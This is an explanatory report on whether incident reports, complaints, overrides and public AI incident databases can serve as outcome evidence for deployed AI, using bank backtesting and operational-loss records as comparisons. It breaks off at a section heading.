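# Incidents, complaints and human overrides as outcome evidence for deployed AI

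## What a backtest needs and what AI deployments record

Outcome evidence for an AI system is any record made after deployment that bears on whether the system's outputs were right or harmful. Some systems produce this evidence almost automatically. When a bank uses a model to forecast how many borrowers will default, it can wait and compare the forecast with the number who do. Bankers call this kind of comparison backtesting.

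Many AI systems don't make predictions of that kind. An assistant that explains an overdraft fee, or a tool that drafts a letter to a customer, produces text that may be right, wrong or harmful, and usually no later event shows which. The companies that run such systems instead use incident reports, complaints, appeals and corrections by their own staff. How much these records can establish depends on what they replace, so this section begins with a loan model.

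### A loan model and its defaults

Suppose a bank has 5,000 new loans and its model gives each one a 2% chance of default within twelve months, for a forecast of 100 defaults. (The numbers here and in the later worked examples are imaginary.) Even if the model is exactly right, the actual count will vary by chance. If the defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 9.9. The count should fall between 81 and 119 in roughly 95 years out of 100. If 130 borrowers default, the count is about three standard deviations above the forecast. A count that high would occur only about once in 500 years if the model were correct, so the bank has good grounds to think its model too optimistic.

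This calculation assumes that defaults are independent, but a recession or the closure of a large local employer makes many borrowers default at the same time. If every pair of loans has correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4,999ρ. A correlation of 0.001, far too small to notice in any pair of loans, raises the standard deviation from 9.9 to about 24. The 130 defaults are then only 1.2 standard deviations above the forecast, which is an ordinary bad year. Whether the count is strong evidence against the model therefore depends on an assumption about correlation that one year's total is not enough to check.

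Still, this is a real test, because the bank had several things in place before anyone did any statistics. It wrote down its 2% forecast before the loans had run their course, so nobody could adjust the forecast to fit the results. It defined default (say, as ninety days behind on payments) clearly enough that two clerks with the same file would classify a loan the same way. It also knew how many loans there were. This is the denominator, the number of uses, decisions, people or miles by which one divides a count of harms to get a rate. With it, the bank can convert 130 defaults into a default rate of 2.6% and compare that with the 2% it forecast. Finally, the bank watched each loan for twelve months, so a loan made in December had as long to go bad as one made in January.

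The bank also recorded nearly every default, because a missed payment shows up in its own ledger even if the borrower never gets in touch and nobody complains. The ledger does have one large gap. The bank sees outcomes only for the loans it made, so its records don't show when it mistakenly turned down someone who would have repaid.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made this sort of test part of their formal *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its three core elements of model validation were a review of the model's design, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with the corresponding actual outcomes. Backtesting, one form of outcomes analysis, had to use a period that the developers had not used to build the model,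 and to observe outcomes at a frequency that matched the forecast's horizon.

In the full text, which the OCC (2011) sent to its banks as a bulletin, the regulators told banks to put expected ranges around their forecasts. When outcomes fell outside a range, banks were to work out whether the model had left out something material, whether its form was wrong in some other way, or whether chance could explain the gap. Banks still had to backtest models that had performed well on data held back during development. The regulators' example was value-at-risk, a forecast of the trading loss a bank should expect to exceed only rarely. They wanted banks to count the days when losses exceeded the forecast and check whether those days clustered, which is the independence problem again. They also cautioned that backtesting is "not a straightforward, mechanical process".

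The 2011 text already covered some models whose outcomes come late or not at all. A model with a long forecast horizon may need years of data before a backtest is possible, so the OCC told banks to use "early warning" metrics from shortly after launch. The bank still had to run the backtest once it had enough data. If a bank had little ability to backtest, for instance because it lacked data, the OCC told it to pay more attention to the model's limitations and make sure senior management knew about them. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't give the bank another way to find out whether the model works.

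On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced all of this with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, which supersedes SR 11-7, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis, in nearly the same words, but gives it two paragraphs and mentions backtesting only as one form of it. The choice of approach depends on the model's objectives, its methodology and the data available. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that they will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

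A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce content) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. The exclusion changed less than it might seem to, because a "model" under the earlier SR 11-7 already had to produce quantitative estimates, and a system that answers customers in prose never fitted that definition well. The Federal Reserve put more qualitative approaches outside SR 11-7's scope but still asked for rigorous controls on them.

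The regulators planned to return to the subject. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the 2011 version, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only a plan on July 9, when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) discussed it.

On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave the agency's examiners a framework for looking at how banks use these systems. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law has called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities, and cites a recent executive order for the term. It lists customer service among the uses. It suggests that banks might sort their systems by the consequences of failure, since a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions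 could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

The parts of the framework relevant to outcome evidence are those on monitoring and reporting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, and its internal reports may include incidents, exceptions to controls, and customer remediation (putting things right for customers the bank has harmed). Morrison Foerster also stress that the framework creates no expectations or requirements for banks. So a US bank with a generative assistant has a list of things it might usefully count, but no equivalent of the 2011 instructions on what to compare the counts with.

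### The records an assistant leaves

A hypothetical bank puts an AI assistant in its mobile app. A customer about to go on holiday asks whether paying by debit card abroad costs anything. The assistant says it doesn't, but the bank charges 3%.

Several things can happen next, and each leaves a different record, or none. The customer may see the charges on a statement, remember the chat and write to the bank, which is a complaint. The customer may instead question the answer during the chat and ask for a person. Transferring the case to someone with more authority is an escalation. If the customer claims the fees back and the assistant refuses, the customer can ask the bank to review that decision, which is an appeal. If the assistant only drafts replies, an employee who knows the fee schedule may strike out the wrong sentence before the reply is sent. That is an override, a human decision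 to reject, change or stop an AI system's output or action. SR 11-7 already had banks analyse overrides of their models.

An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused or contributed to harm, such as the customer's unexpected fees. The employee's catch is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. A bank may open an incident file only when it discovers that the assistant has given the same wrong answer to several hundred people, and the law requires operators to report some kinds of incident. One fault can therefore produce several hundred harmed customers, a dozen complaints, four escalations and one incident file. Adding these up would count the same harm more than once.

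Perhaps the most likely result is that the customer does nothing. They might pay the fees without noticing, notice them but have forgotten the chat, or remember the chat and decide that a few euros are not worth the trouble.

The assistant meets nearly every condition less well than the loan model does, though the gap varies. The bank could fix a prediction in advance by testing the assistant before launch and recording the rate of harmful answers, say one in a thousand, as its forecast. Defining the outcome is harder. The wrong fee is a clear case, but suppose the assistant describes one savings account correctly and never mentions a better one. Two reviewers could easily disagree on whether that harmed the customer, and if the bank changes how it classifies such cases, the measured error rate will change even though the assistant hasn't.

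The denominator is easy to get because the bank's servers log every conversation, but the bank has to choose whether to count conversations, customers or messages. A million conversations might come from 300,000 customers, and an assistant that takes five messages to settle what it used to settle in two will look safer per message without being any safer. The observation period needed depends on the type of error, since a wrong answer about a card fee surfaces within a month or so, while one about the tax on a pension transfer might take years.

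A backtest and an AI deployment differ most in what gets recorded. The log holds every answer the assistant gave but doesn't mark the wrong ones, so the bank depends on someone noticing an error and acting on it. In 2011 the OCC warned that bank employees who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that favours them, and there is no reason to expect better of customers. Some customers will complain when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, but it can wrongly grant refunds for a long time before any customer objects.

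### Thirty reports

A simple identity makes the difficulty exact:

reports = uses × harm rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations in a quarter and harms the customer in 0.1% of them. That makes 1,000 harmed customers if each has one such conversation. If 30% of them notice the harm and 10% of those who notice report it, the bank receives 30 reports. The other 970 cases are the underreporting. The capture rate, which is the share of all real harms that the channel records, is 30% × 10% = 3%.

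Now suppose the bank improves the assistant so that it harms half as many people, and in the same quarter adds a "report a problem" button that doubles the reporting rate among customers who notice the harm. Of 500 harmed customers, 150 notice and 20% of those report, so the bank again receives 30 reports. A manager who looked only at the count would conclude that the improvement had done nothing. If the bank had added the button without improving the assistant, reports would have risen to 60, and the same manager might have taken a working assistant out of service.

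The identity can be rearranged to estimate harm from reports, but only with a figure for the capture rate. Suppose the bank knows only that the rate is between 1% and 10%. Thirty reports could then mean anywhere from 300 to 3,000 harmed customers. Chance variation matters much less. With 30 reports, it puts the long-run average number of reports between about 20 and 43. More data would narrow the second range but not the first.

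If the capture rate is unknown but steady, the bank can still detect large changes in harm, but a low rate makes smaller changes much harder to detect. If harm doubled, reports would rise from about 30 to 60, a jump far too large to be chance. If harm rose by 20%, the bank should expect 36 reports instead of 30. That difference is about one standard deviation, so it would appear fairly often even with no change in the assistant. A bank that could see every harmed customer would see the count rise from 1,000 to 1,200 the next quarter and have no doubt that harm had increased.

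The identity also counts only true reports, but some customers complain about correct answers. If one in 100,000 of the unharmed conversations leads to a mistaken complaint, that adds ten reports to the thirty, so a quarter of the total are mistaken. The identity treats all harms alike, too. If a serious harm occurs once in a million conversations, the sort of rare event that the OCC's examiners may ask about, a 3% capture rate means the bank would need about 33 million conversations to expect one report. Serious harms are probably easier to notice and more worth reporting than a small fee, so their capture rate may be much higher, but the bank cannot infer it from ordinary complaints.

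Reporting lag, the time between a harm and its appearance in the record, can also distort comparisons between months. If January's conversations will eventually produce 30 reports, 12 might arrive in January, 10 in February and 8 in March. A bank that compares the 12 it has at the end of January with the complete 30 for the previous October will see an apparent fall of 60%, although nothing has changed. The loan model avoids this because the bank waits twelve months for every loan before counting its outcome. A bank can do the same with complaints by counting each month's reports after the same waiting period, provided that customers don't become quicker or slower to report.

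### Two positions on such records

One position is that records like these can replace realized losses. A bank could state in advance how many confirmed complaints per million conversations it expects, keep its reporting channels unchanged, wait a set number of months, and treat an excess much as it would treat more defaults than it had predicted. The share of harmed customers who complain can be small, but it must stay constant or the bank must be able to measure it.

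The other position is that incidents, complaints and overrides can only prompt investigation. On this view, a complaint is a reason to review one conversation, and the review sometimes reveals a fault that has affected thousands of people. The number of complaints is hard to interpret, because a low count may mean that the assistant is safe or that customers have given up complaining, and a high count may mean that the assistant is dangerous or that the complaint button is easy to find. The 2011 guidance is closer to this position, since it allowed early-warning metrics to supplement a backtest but not to replace it. For a slow model, however, it was possible to assume that the backtest would come eventually. The assistant may never have one, so it matters much more whether anyone can determine the capture rate.

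## Bank records of operational losses

Banks ran into a similar difficulty with fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. When the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings bank in 1995, nobody had a forecast of rogue trading to compare the loss with. Supervisors call this kind of danger operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. A bank can count the loans it has made but not the chances its staff have had to commit fraud.

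Basel II, the international capital standard of 2004, required banks to hold capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) against operational risk. With their supervisor's approval, banks could calculate the amount with their own models. The rules for these models are in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (AMA). The committee, an international body of bank supervisors, wanted each bank to hold enough capital to cover a year's operational losses in about 999 years out of 1,000. Each model had to combine the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, experts' scenarios of severe losses, and measures of the bank's business environment and controls.

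A bank needed five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. That is far too little to backtest a one-in-1,000-year figure. Suppose a bank's capital is so low that losses exceed it once in 100 years on average, ten times as often as the rules intend. The bank would still have a 95% chance of going five years without such a loss.

Banks could check the more ordinary parts of their models, such as the yearly number of small losses, but they relied on scenarios for the largest losses. Many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios above €10 million as recorded losses of that size, according to *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. Scenarios are meant to cover losses a bank hasn't yet suffered, so this difference isn't a fault in itself. But the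 committee also wanted banks to check their scenarios against actual losses over time, and these banks had few large losses to use.

### Which losses enter the record

The Basel categories already cover AI faults. Their examples of operational losses include "model errors", listed as a product flaw, and the misoperation of a model or system. If the assistant in the earlier example misstates the card fee and the bank refunds the customers, the refunds are an operational loss. If no customer asks for a refund, the bank has no loss to record. A loss database measures what failures cost the bank, which can be very different from what they cost its customers. It also leaves out near misses that cost nothing.

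Banks leave small losses out of their records because recording every one would be expensive. Under the AMA rules, each bank set its own threshold, with €10,000 given as an example. The current international rules, in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, set it at €20,000. Suppose a bank refunds €30 to each of 400 customers. The total, €12,000, is above the older example but below the current threshold. If another 300 customers get the same refund the next year, the total reaches €21,000 and the event qualifies, because the current rules add up an event's costs over ten years. But if the bank treats each of the 700 refunds as a separate event, none of them is recorded. A high threshold therefore works much better for rare, expensive failures than for a fault that costs many people a little.

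A single bank has few large losses to learn from, so banks also pool their records. ORX, an association that banks founded in 2002, collects losses of at least €20,000 under shared definitions. Its database holds 1,292,110 events with gross losses totaling €674 billion, according to ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026), which draws on 79 banks.

Pooling losses shows a bank what has gone wrong elsewhere, but it doesn't provide a good denominator for calculating failure rates. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) divides ORX losses by the banks' total income to allow for the growing number and size of members. Income is a crude proxy for the number of chances to fail, because a bank could double the conversations its assistant handles without earning any more. ORX also keeps its members anonymous, so Aldasoro and colleagues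 could not link a loss to a particular bank and check whether its controls were weak.

Commercial vendors compile another kind of loss database, using news reports, court filings and companies' filings with the US securities regulator. These databases overrepresent large losses, which are more likely to attract attention. Collections of AI incidents drawn from the news have the same problem. Suppose there are 1,000 losses of $2 million, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, and 100 losses of $50 million, each with a 40% chance. The public record will contain about 50 of the smaller losses and 40 of the larger, so large losses will appear to be 44% of the total when they are 9%. Anyone who knew the two chances could estimate the original numbers by dividing each public count by the matching chance.

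Nobody knows those chances in practice, so de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, estimated them together with the distribution of losses. They worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston with two vendors' records of US losses above $1 million. If f(x) is the true distribution of loss sizes and G(x) the chance that a loss of size x becomes public, the losses in the public record have the distribution

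f(x)G(x) / ∫ f(x)G(x) dx

The researchers assumed that the logarithm of a loss followed an exponential distribution and that the chance of publicity rose with the size of the loss along an S-shaped curve. They then chose the parameters that made the recorded losses most likely. In both databases, a loss of about $86 million had an even chance of appearing. The largest 1% of losses exceeded $300 million in the raw data, but only about $20 million after correcting for the lower chance that small losses were publicized.

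However, this method corrects the mix of sizes much better than it corrects the total. If the vendors had missed a random half of the losses of every size, G(x) would be half as large throughout, but that factor would cancel in the formula and the recorded losses would have the same distribution. The method rules out such a gap only by assuming that the very largest losses almost always become public. For the number of losses, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues relied on conversations with banks, which suggested that a typical large international bank had 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year. An AI operator could use the same method to estimate how much more likely serious harms are to be recorded than minor ones, but it would still need another source for the overall share of harms that are recorded.

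### How long losses take to surface

Aldasoro and colleagues also measured the reporting lag, using more than 700,000 losses at 74 large banks from 2002 to the end of 2017. Each record included the dates when the event occurred, when staff discovered it and when the loss entered the accounts. On average, staff discovered an event 251 days after it occurred, and the loss entered the accounts 184 days after that.

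| Type of loss | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to accounts | Total days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technology and infrastructure | 77 | 63 | 139 |
| Disasters | 60 | 132 | 192 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
| Transactions and processing | 254 | 143 | 397 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 448 |
| Employee-related | 165 | 448 | 613 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |
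| All | 251 | 184 | 435 |

(Some totals differ by a day because of rounding.)

An AI assistant could produce losses at either end of this table. Staff will probably notice the same day if it stops working, but if it gives customers unsuitable advice, the loss belongs under business practices, where discovery took 566 days. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that long legal proceedings delay the accounting of such losses, but that doesn't explain the delay in discovering them.

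The lag before discovery also varies by region, averaging 146 days in North America and 486 in Eastern Europe. The researchers suggest that differences in supervision may be part of the reason. These averages are probably too low, because the data contain only losses that banks had already found and would miss, for example, a 2016 loss that surfaced in 2021.

For the same reason, the latest periods in any loss database look better than they were. Aldasoro and colleagues had data into early 2019 but discarded everything after 2017. ORX's *Fraud drives frequency in operational risk losses* gave 76,620 events for 2022, and a year later its *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade* gave 79,307 for the same year, 3.5% more. Late reports could explain the increase, but so could a change in membership.

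Both the number of recorded losses and their amounts grow over time. Significant losses can keep increasing for years after the first report, according to ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026). ORX found that total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but some of that fall may disappear as banks add and revise entries.

### Estimating the reports still to come

Throwing away the last year of data is safe, but it does little to help a company find out whether its current system is harming people. Insurers have a better method. They must set money aside for accidents that have happened but have not yet led to a claim, so they estimate the number of these "incurred but not reported" claims from how quickly earlier claims arrived.

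Suppose a bank sorts its incidents by the quarter in which they occurred and notes how many it knew about after one, two, three and four quarters, counting the quarter of the incident as the first. By the end of the year it has this record:

| Quarter of incident | Known after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 16 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Second | 24 | 42 | 54 | |
| Third | 12 | 21 | | |
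| Fourth | 20 | | | |

The latest counts, which are the last number in each row, are 40, 54, 21 and 20 from top to bottom, so incidents seem to have fallen sharply in the second half of the year.

To correct this, the bank works out how much a count usually grows from one column to the next. The first three quarters had 52 known incidents after one quarter and 91 after two, so the count grew by a factor of 1.75. The same calculation gives 90/70, or about 1.29, for the next step and 40/36, or about 1.11, for the last. The three factors multiply to 2.5, which means that 40% of reports arrive within the first quarter. The fourth quarter's 20 known incidents therefore give an estimate of 20/0.4 = 50. The corrected series is 40, 60, 30 and 50, so incidents rose at the end of the year even though the raw counts barely changed.

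The estimate of 50 is rough. Given chance variation, the first 20 reports are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 31 to 77, even if the 40% is exactly right. The method also assumes that no reports arrive after four quarters, and Aldasoro and colleagues' figures for business practices show how wrong that could be. More importantly, the estimate covers only reports that will eventually arrive. Every column of the table leaves out harms that nobody will ever report, so the method corrects for reporting lag but not for underreporting.

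### Replaced models and changed habits

Insurers can use old claims because accidents tend to come to light in much the same way from year to year. An AI operator, however, may have replaced its model since the earlier errors were recorded. If the bank changes its assistant's model every six months and takes the average 251 days to discover an error, it will already have replaced the model that made the error.

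This can make a good replacement look bad. Suppose the old model ran for one quarter and caused 50 incidents that customers will eventually report, and its replacement causes 10 in the next quarter. During that next quarter, the bank receives 4 reports about the new model (40% of 10) and 15 about the old one (the 30% of its 50 that arrive a quarter later). If the bank assigns all 19 to the new model, the correction gives 19/0.4, or about 48 incidents, which is close to the old model's 50 even though the new model caused only 10.

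The bank can avoid that mistake by recording which model produced each answer and when. The current Basel rules already require the dates of occurrence, discovery and accounting, so adding a model version would be a small change. But the reports would still arrive just as slowly, and the bank would get a reliable count for the old model two or three quarters too late to act on it. For the new model, it would have 4 reports and an arrival pattern estimated from a different system. If the new model makes fewer mistakes about card fees and more about pensions, its reports will come in later, and the 40% will be wrong. Replacing the model may also prevent some reports, for instance if customers lose access to their old chats and can no longer show what the assistant told them.

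The 40% can also become wrong if reporting habits change. Suppose a new complaint button leads people to report the same incidents sooner, so that 60% of reports arrive in the first quarter. If the true total is still 50, the bank will know of 30 incidents after one quarter and estimate 75. It will discover the error only in later quarters.

Long records don't help much with this. The committee currently calls for ten years of loss data, but it considers the data most relevant when they are clearly linked to the bank's current activities and technology. Ten years of incidents from an AI assistant would mostly come from models the bank no longer uses.

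### The end of the banks' own models

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed removing the AMA, so that banks would no longer model operational risk for capital purposes. The committee's review had found the AMA too complex, and banks' modelling practices so varied that their results were hard to compare. This had made capital calculations more variable and weakened confidence in banks' capital ratios.

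Published estimates of the capital needed to cover operational losses varied widely with the assumptions and methods used. For a bank with 60 losses above $1 million a year, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues calculated a capital requirement of $600 million or $4.0 billion, depending on which end of a reasonable range they used for the parameter describing how common very large losses are. Aldasoro and colleagues applied two established methods to the same ORX data and got €57 billion and €117 billion for the whole group of banks. Extreme losses were too rare to show which figure was right, and a bank that chose the lower one had to hold less capital.

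The replacement is a formula. It starts from a measure of the bank's size based on its financial statements, and for larger banks it then adjusts the result for past losses. If B is the amount based on size and L is fifteen times the bank's average annual losses over ten years, the bank multiplies B by

ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

When L equals B, the multiplier is 1. A bank with twice that level of losses holds about 24% more capital. Loss history still affects how much capital a bank holds, but the bank no longer has to forecast anything, so there is no forecast to test. National supervisors may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank. Past losses then don't affect capital, although banks must still disclose them.

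The United States has been slower to change. In March 2026 its banking agencies proposed to drop the model-based approaches and standardize the treatment of operational risk (Forvis Mazars, *U.S. Reg Capital Framework Basel III the Expanded Risk Based Approach*). The proposal would also lower charges for activities with a history of lower operational risk, such as investment management (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). On December 1, EconoTimes reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its Basel III rules (*Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

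Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, accepts that banks were partly at fault but argues that serious failures by regulators also undermined the approach. Better supervision might well have narrowed the differences between banks, but it's harder to see how it could have provided enough data on extreme losses to test a one-in-1,000-year estimate.

The objection is weaker when a bank uses a model only to manage its own risks, because its results don't have to match other banks' and a low estimate doesn't reduce its capital. Many banks saw an opportunity to adapt their old models to day-to-day risk management, according to ORX's *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024).

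## Public databases of AI incidents

Three free databases collect AI failures, mostly from press reports: the AI Incident Database (AIID); the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries; and the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. Their totals depend a good deal on how each database finds events and what it counts as a single event, though people often cite the totals as a measure of how much harm AI does.

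### From news story to entry

Volunteers supply most of AIID's material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors sent in an article they had happened to read about an incident, rather than searching for incidents.

A human editor then decides whether to admit it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check that there was a specific event, that an identifiable AI system helped cause it, that someone suffered harm or nearly did, and that the evidence is adequate. For causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't investigate the facts themselves, so an entry records what somebody has publicly alleged. In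 the earlier example, the customer relied on a wrong answer about card fees and lost money, so the incident would qualify, but only if a public source described it.

Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) attach later articles about the same event to the existing entry. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation months later, the database still lists one incident.

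AIM is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry first groups articles about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The larger model then labels the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Finally, another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM to determine whether they should be merged. AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. The regulator's notice about the robotaxi could therefore produce a second entry.

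AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so it has an entry on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data center. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to this entry because no AI application caused the smog. AIID's editors would probably reject it for that reason, but it is a sensible entry for someone studying public disputes about the AI industry.

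### One series of hacks

In early October 2026, hackers stole personal data from several South Korean financial firms, reportedly with the help of AI. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has three entries about this, all dated October 3. One describes the theft of data on 146 housing-loan agents at Hyundai Capital. Another covers Hyundai Capital and four banks, and mentions the same 146 agents. The third is about attacks on the country's financial firms in general. A count of the entries therefore includes the Hyundai Capital theft at least twice.

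AIID's rules could lead to several other counts. Editors can record one incident if the sources describe a single operation by the same attackers. If the five thefts are documented separately, editors can record five incidents, or six with an entry for the whole campaign. They might also leave the campaign out, because AIID's rules call for a source that clearly supports the AI's role, and AIM's explanation of the general entry mentions only a possibility that the hackers used AI.

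AIM also lists warnings as hazards. Its entries from the same few days include remarks on AI safety by the head of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and by a former OpenAI engineer. The engineer's entry mentions an attack on another AI company, apparently the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so an old incident can reappear in a new hazard entry. By contrast, AIID has a single entry for an automated system at the chat service Discord that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

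Duplicate entries can distort trends in incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to establish a trend.

### What makes the totals rise

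The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) reached a record 435 incidents in January 2026, and its total was about 18,100 incidents and hazards by early October.

The 55% rise in AIID is much too large to be chance, but it could come from more use, more harm per use or a higher capture rate, and the database can't show which. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. If growth was steady within each year, average use in 2025 was about 2.6 times that of 2024. If all AI use grew that much, a constant capture rate would mean that harm per use fell by about 40%. Harm per use would not have changed if the capture rate also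 fell by 40%, and would have fallen by about 70% if press attention doubled the capture rate.

It's hard to tell even whether press attention to incidents has grown. The OECD says incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share could mean AI has become safer relative to its use, or just that newspapers now write more about AI companies' profits and products.

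The editors' choices also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new AIID entries from May to July 2026, compared with the 108 Atherton reported for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed manipulated videos around its election, then checked the local press and worked backwards through earlier coverage. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

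Many of the new entries are about old events. Of the 122 lowest-numbered entries in that batch, only 41 have incident dates between May and July 2026, while 37 are dated 2025. Those 37 alone would raise the 2025 total by about a tenth. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the totals for past years keep changing. The latest year's total is incomplete, as it is for bank losses, but here the later additions depend partly on what an editor decides to look up.

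The OECD replaced AIM's classification method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries, so comparisons across that date may partly reflect the change in method. Additions to the database can also speed up suddenly. An earlier copy of the OECD listing, with its newest entry from September 16, 2026, gave a total of about 17,048. The total then grew by roughly 58 a day until October 4, although the OECD gives an average of 30 a day. The faster growth could reflect a rise in incidents or the processing of a backlog.

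Stanford HAI point out that both databases show a sharp increase despite their different methods. Mengesha and colleagues think the databases draw on largely the same news sources, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey doesn't rely on news reports. The share of organizations reporting any AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This gives some support to the idea that incidents are increasing, though companies may also have become better at noticing them.

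### Harms that reach the press

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm must pass to enter one of these databases. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize AI as a cause, make a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a diffuse one has a 30% chance. Because these chances multiply, the dramatic harm has a 53% chance of appearing in the database and the diffuse one about 0.07%, which makes the dramatic harm more than 700 times as likely to appear.

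A chatbot that produces a shocking answer in English will probably pass every stage on the way into an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. Each applicant knows only that the lender refused them, nobody has the money to sue, and the lender may eventually replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. The method described earlier for correcting public bank losses for their size is hard to apply to AI harms, because they have no common unit like dollars.

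Studies that use the databases describe similar gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children from all three databases, found that the databases favor sudden, legally visible and alarming events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. None of the entries contains a child's own account, since the information always comes through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, warns that large companies from English-speaking countries are overrepresented because of reliance on the media.

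Some of that concentration may reflect where incidents actually happen. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports 39 AIID incidents for Tesla and 36 for Facebook, about 6% each. These companies have so many drivers and users that they could have many incidents even if their systems were safer than average. They are also famous enough that reporters will write about minor failures, so the count combines the effects of scale and press attention.

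### Classification and missing details

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. Even with a fixed definition, people classify entries differently. Mengesha and colleagues asked three people to judge whether AIID entries matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, and four to judge matches to a question about chatbots. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for the vehicles and 0.68 for the chatbots. Agreement between a language model and the people was slightly higher, at 0.69 and 0.81. With so few raters, this is only a rough check, but it suggests that automated classification adds less error than one might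 expect and that human judgment isn't a very reliable standard.

Researchers at MIT use a language model to sort all of AIID's entries by cause, type of risk and severity. They found that fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to AI that wasn't capable or robust enough fell. Tools that generate images, video or voices were involved in about half of all reported incidents. A category's share of recorded incidents can fall even as the number of incidents in it rises. If capability failures rose from 60 of 100 incidents to 100 of 300, their share would fall from 60% to 33%. The same applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which divides AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage.

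The entries often lack the details an engineer would need. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* notes that version numbers are missing, which makes it difficult to tell whether a later model still has a fault. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), AIID attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". That may be right, but a developer can't tell from it whether to change the training data, the instructions or the filter on the model's answers.

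### Dividing by use

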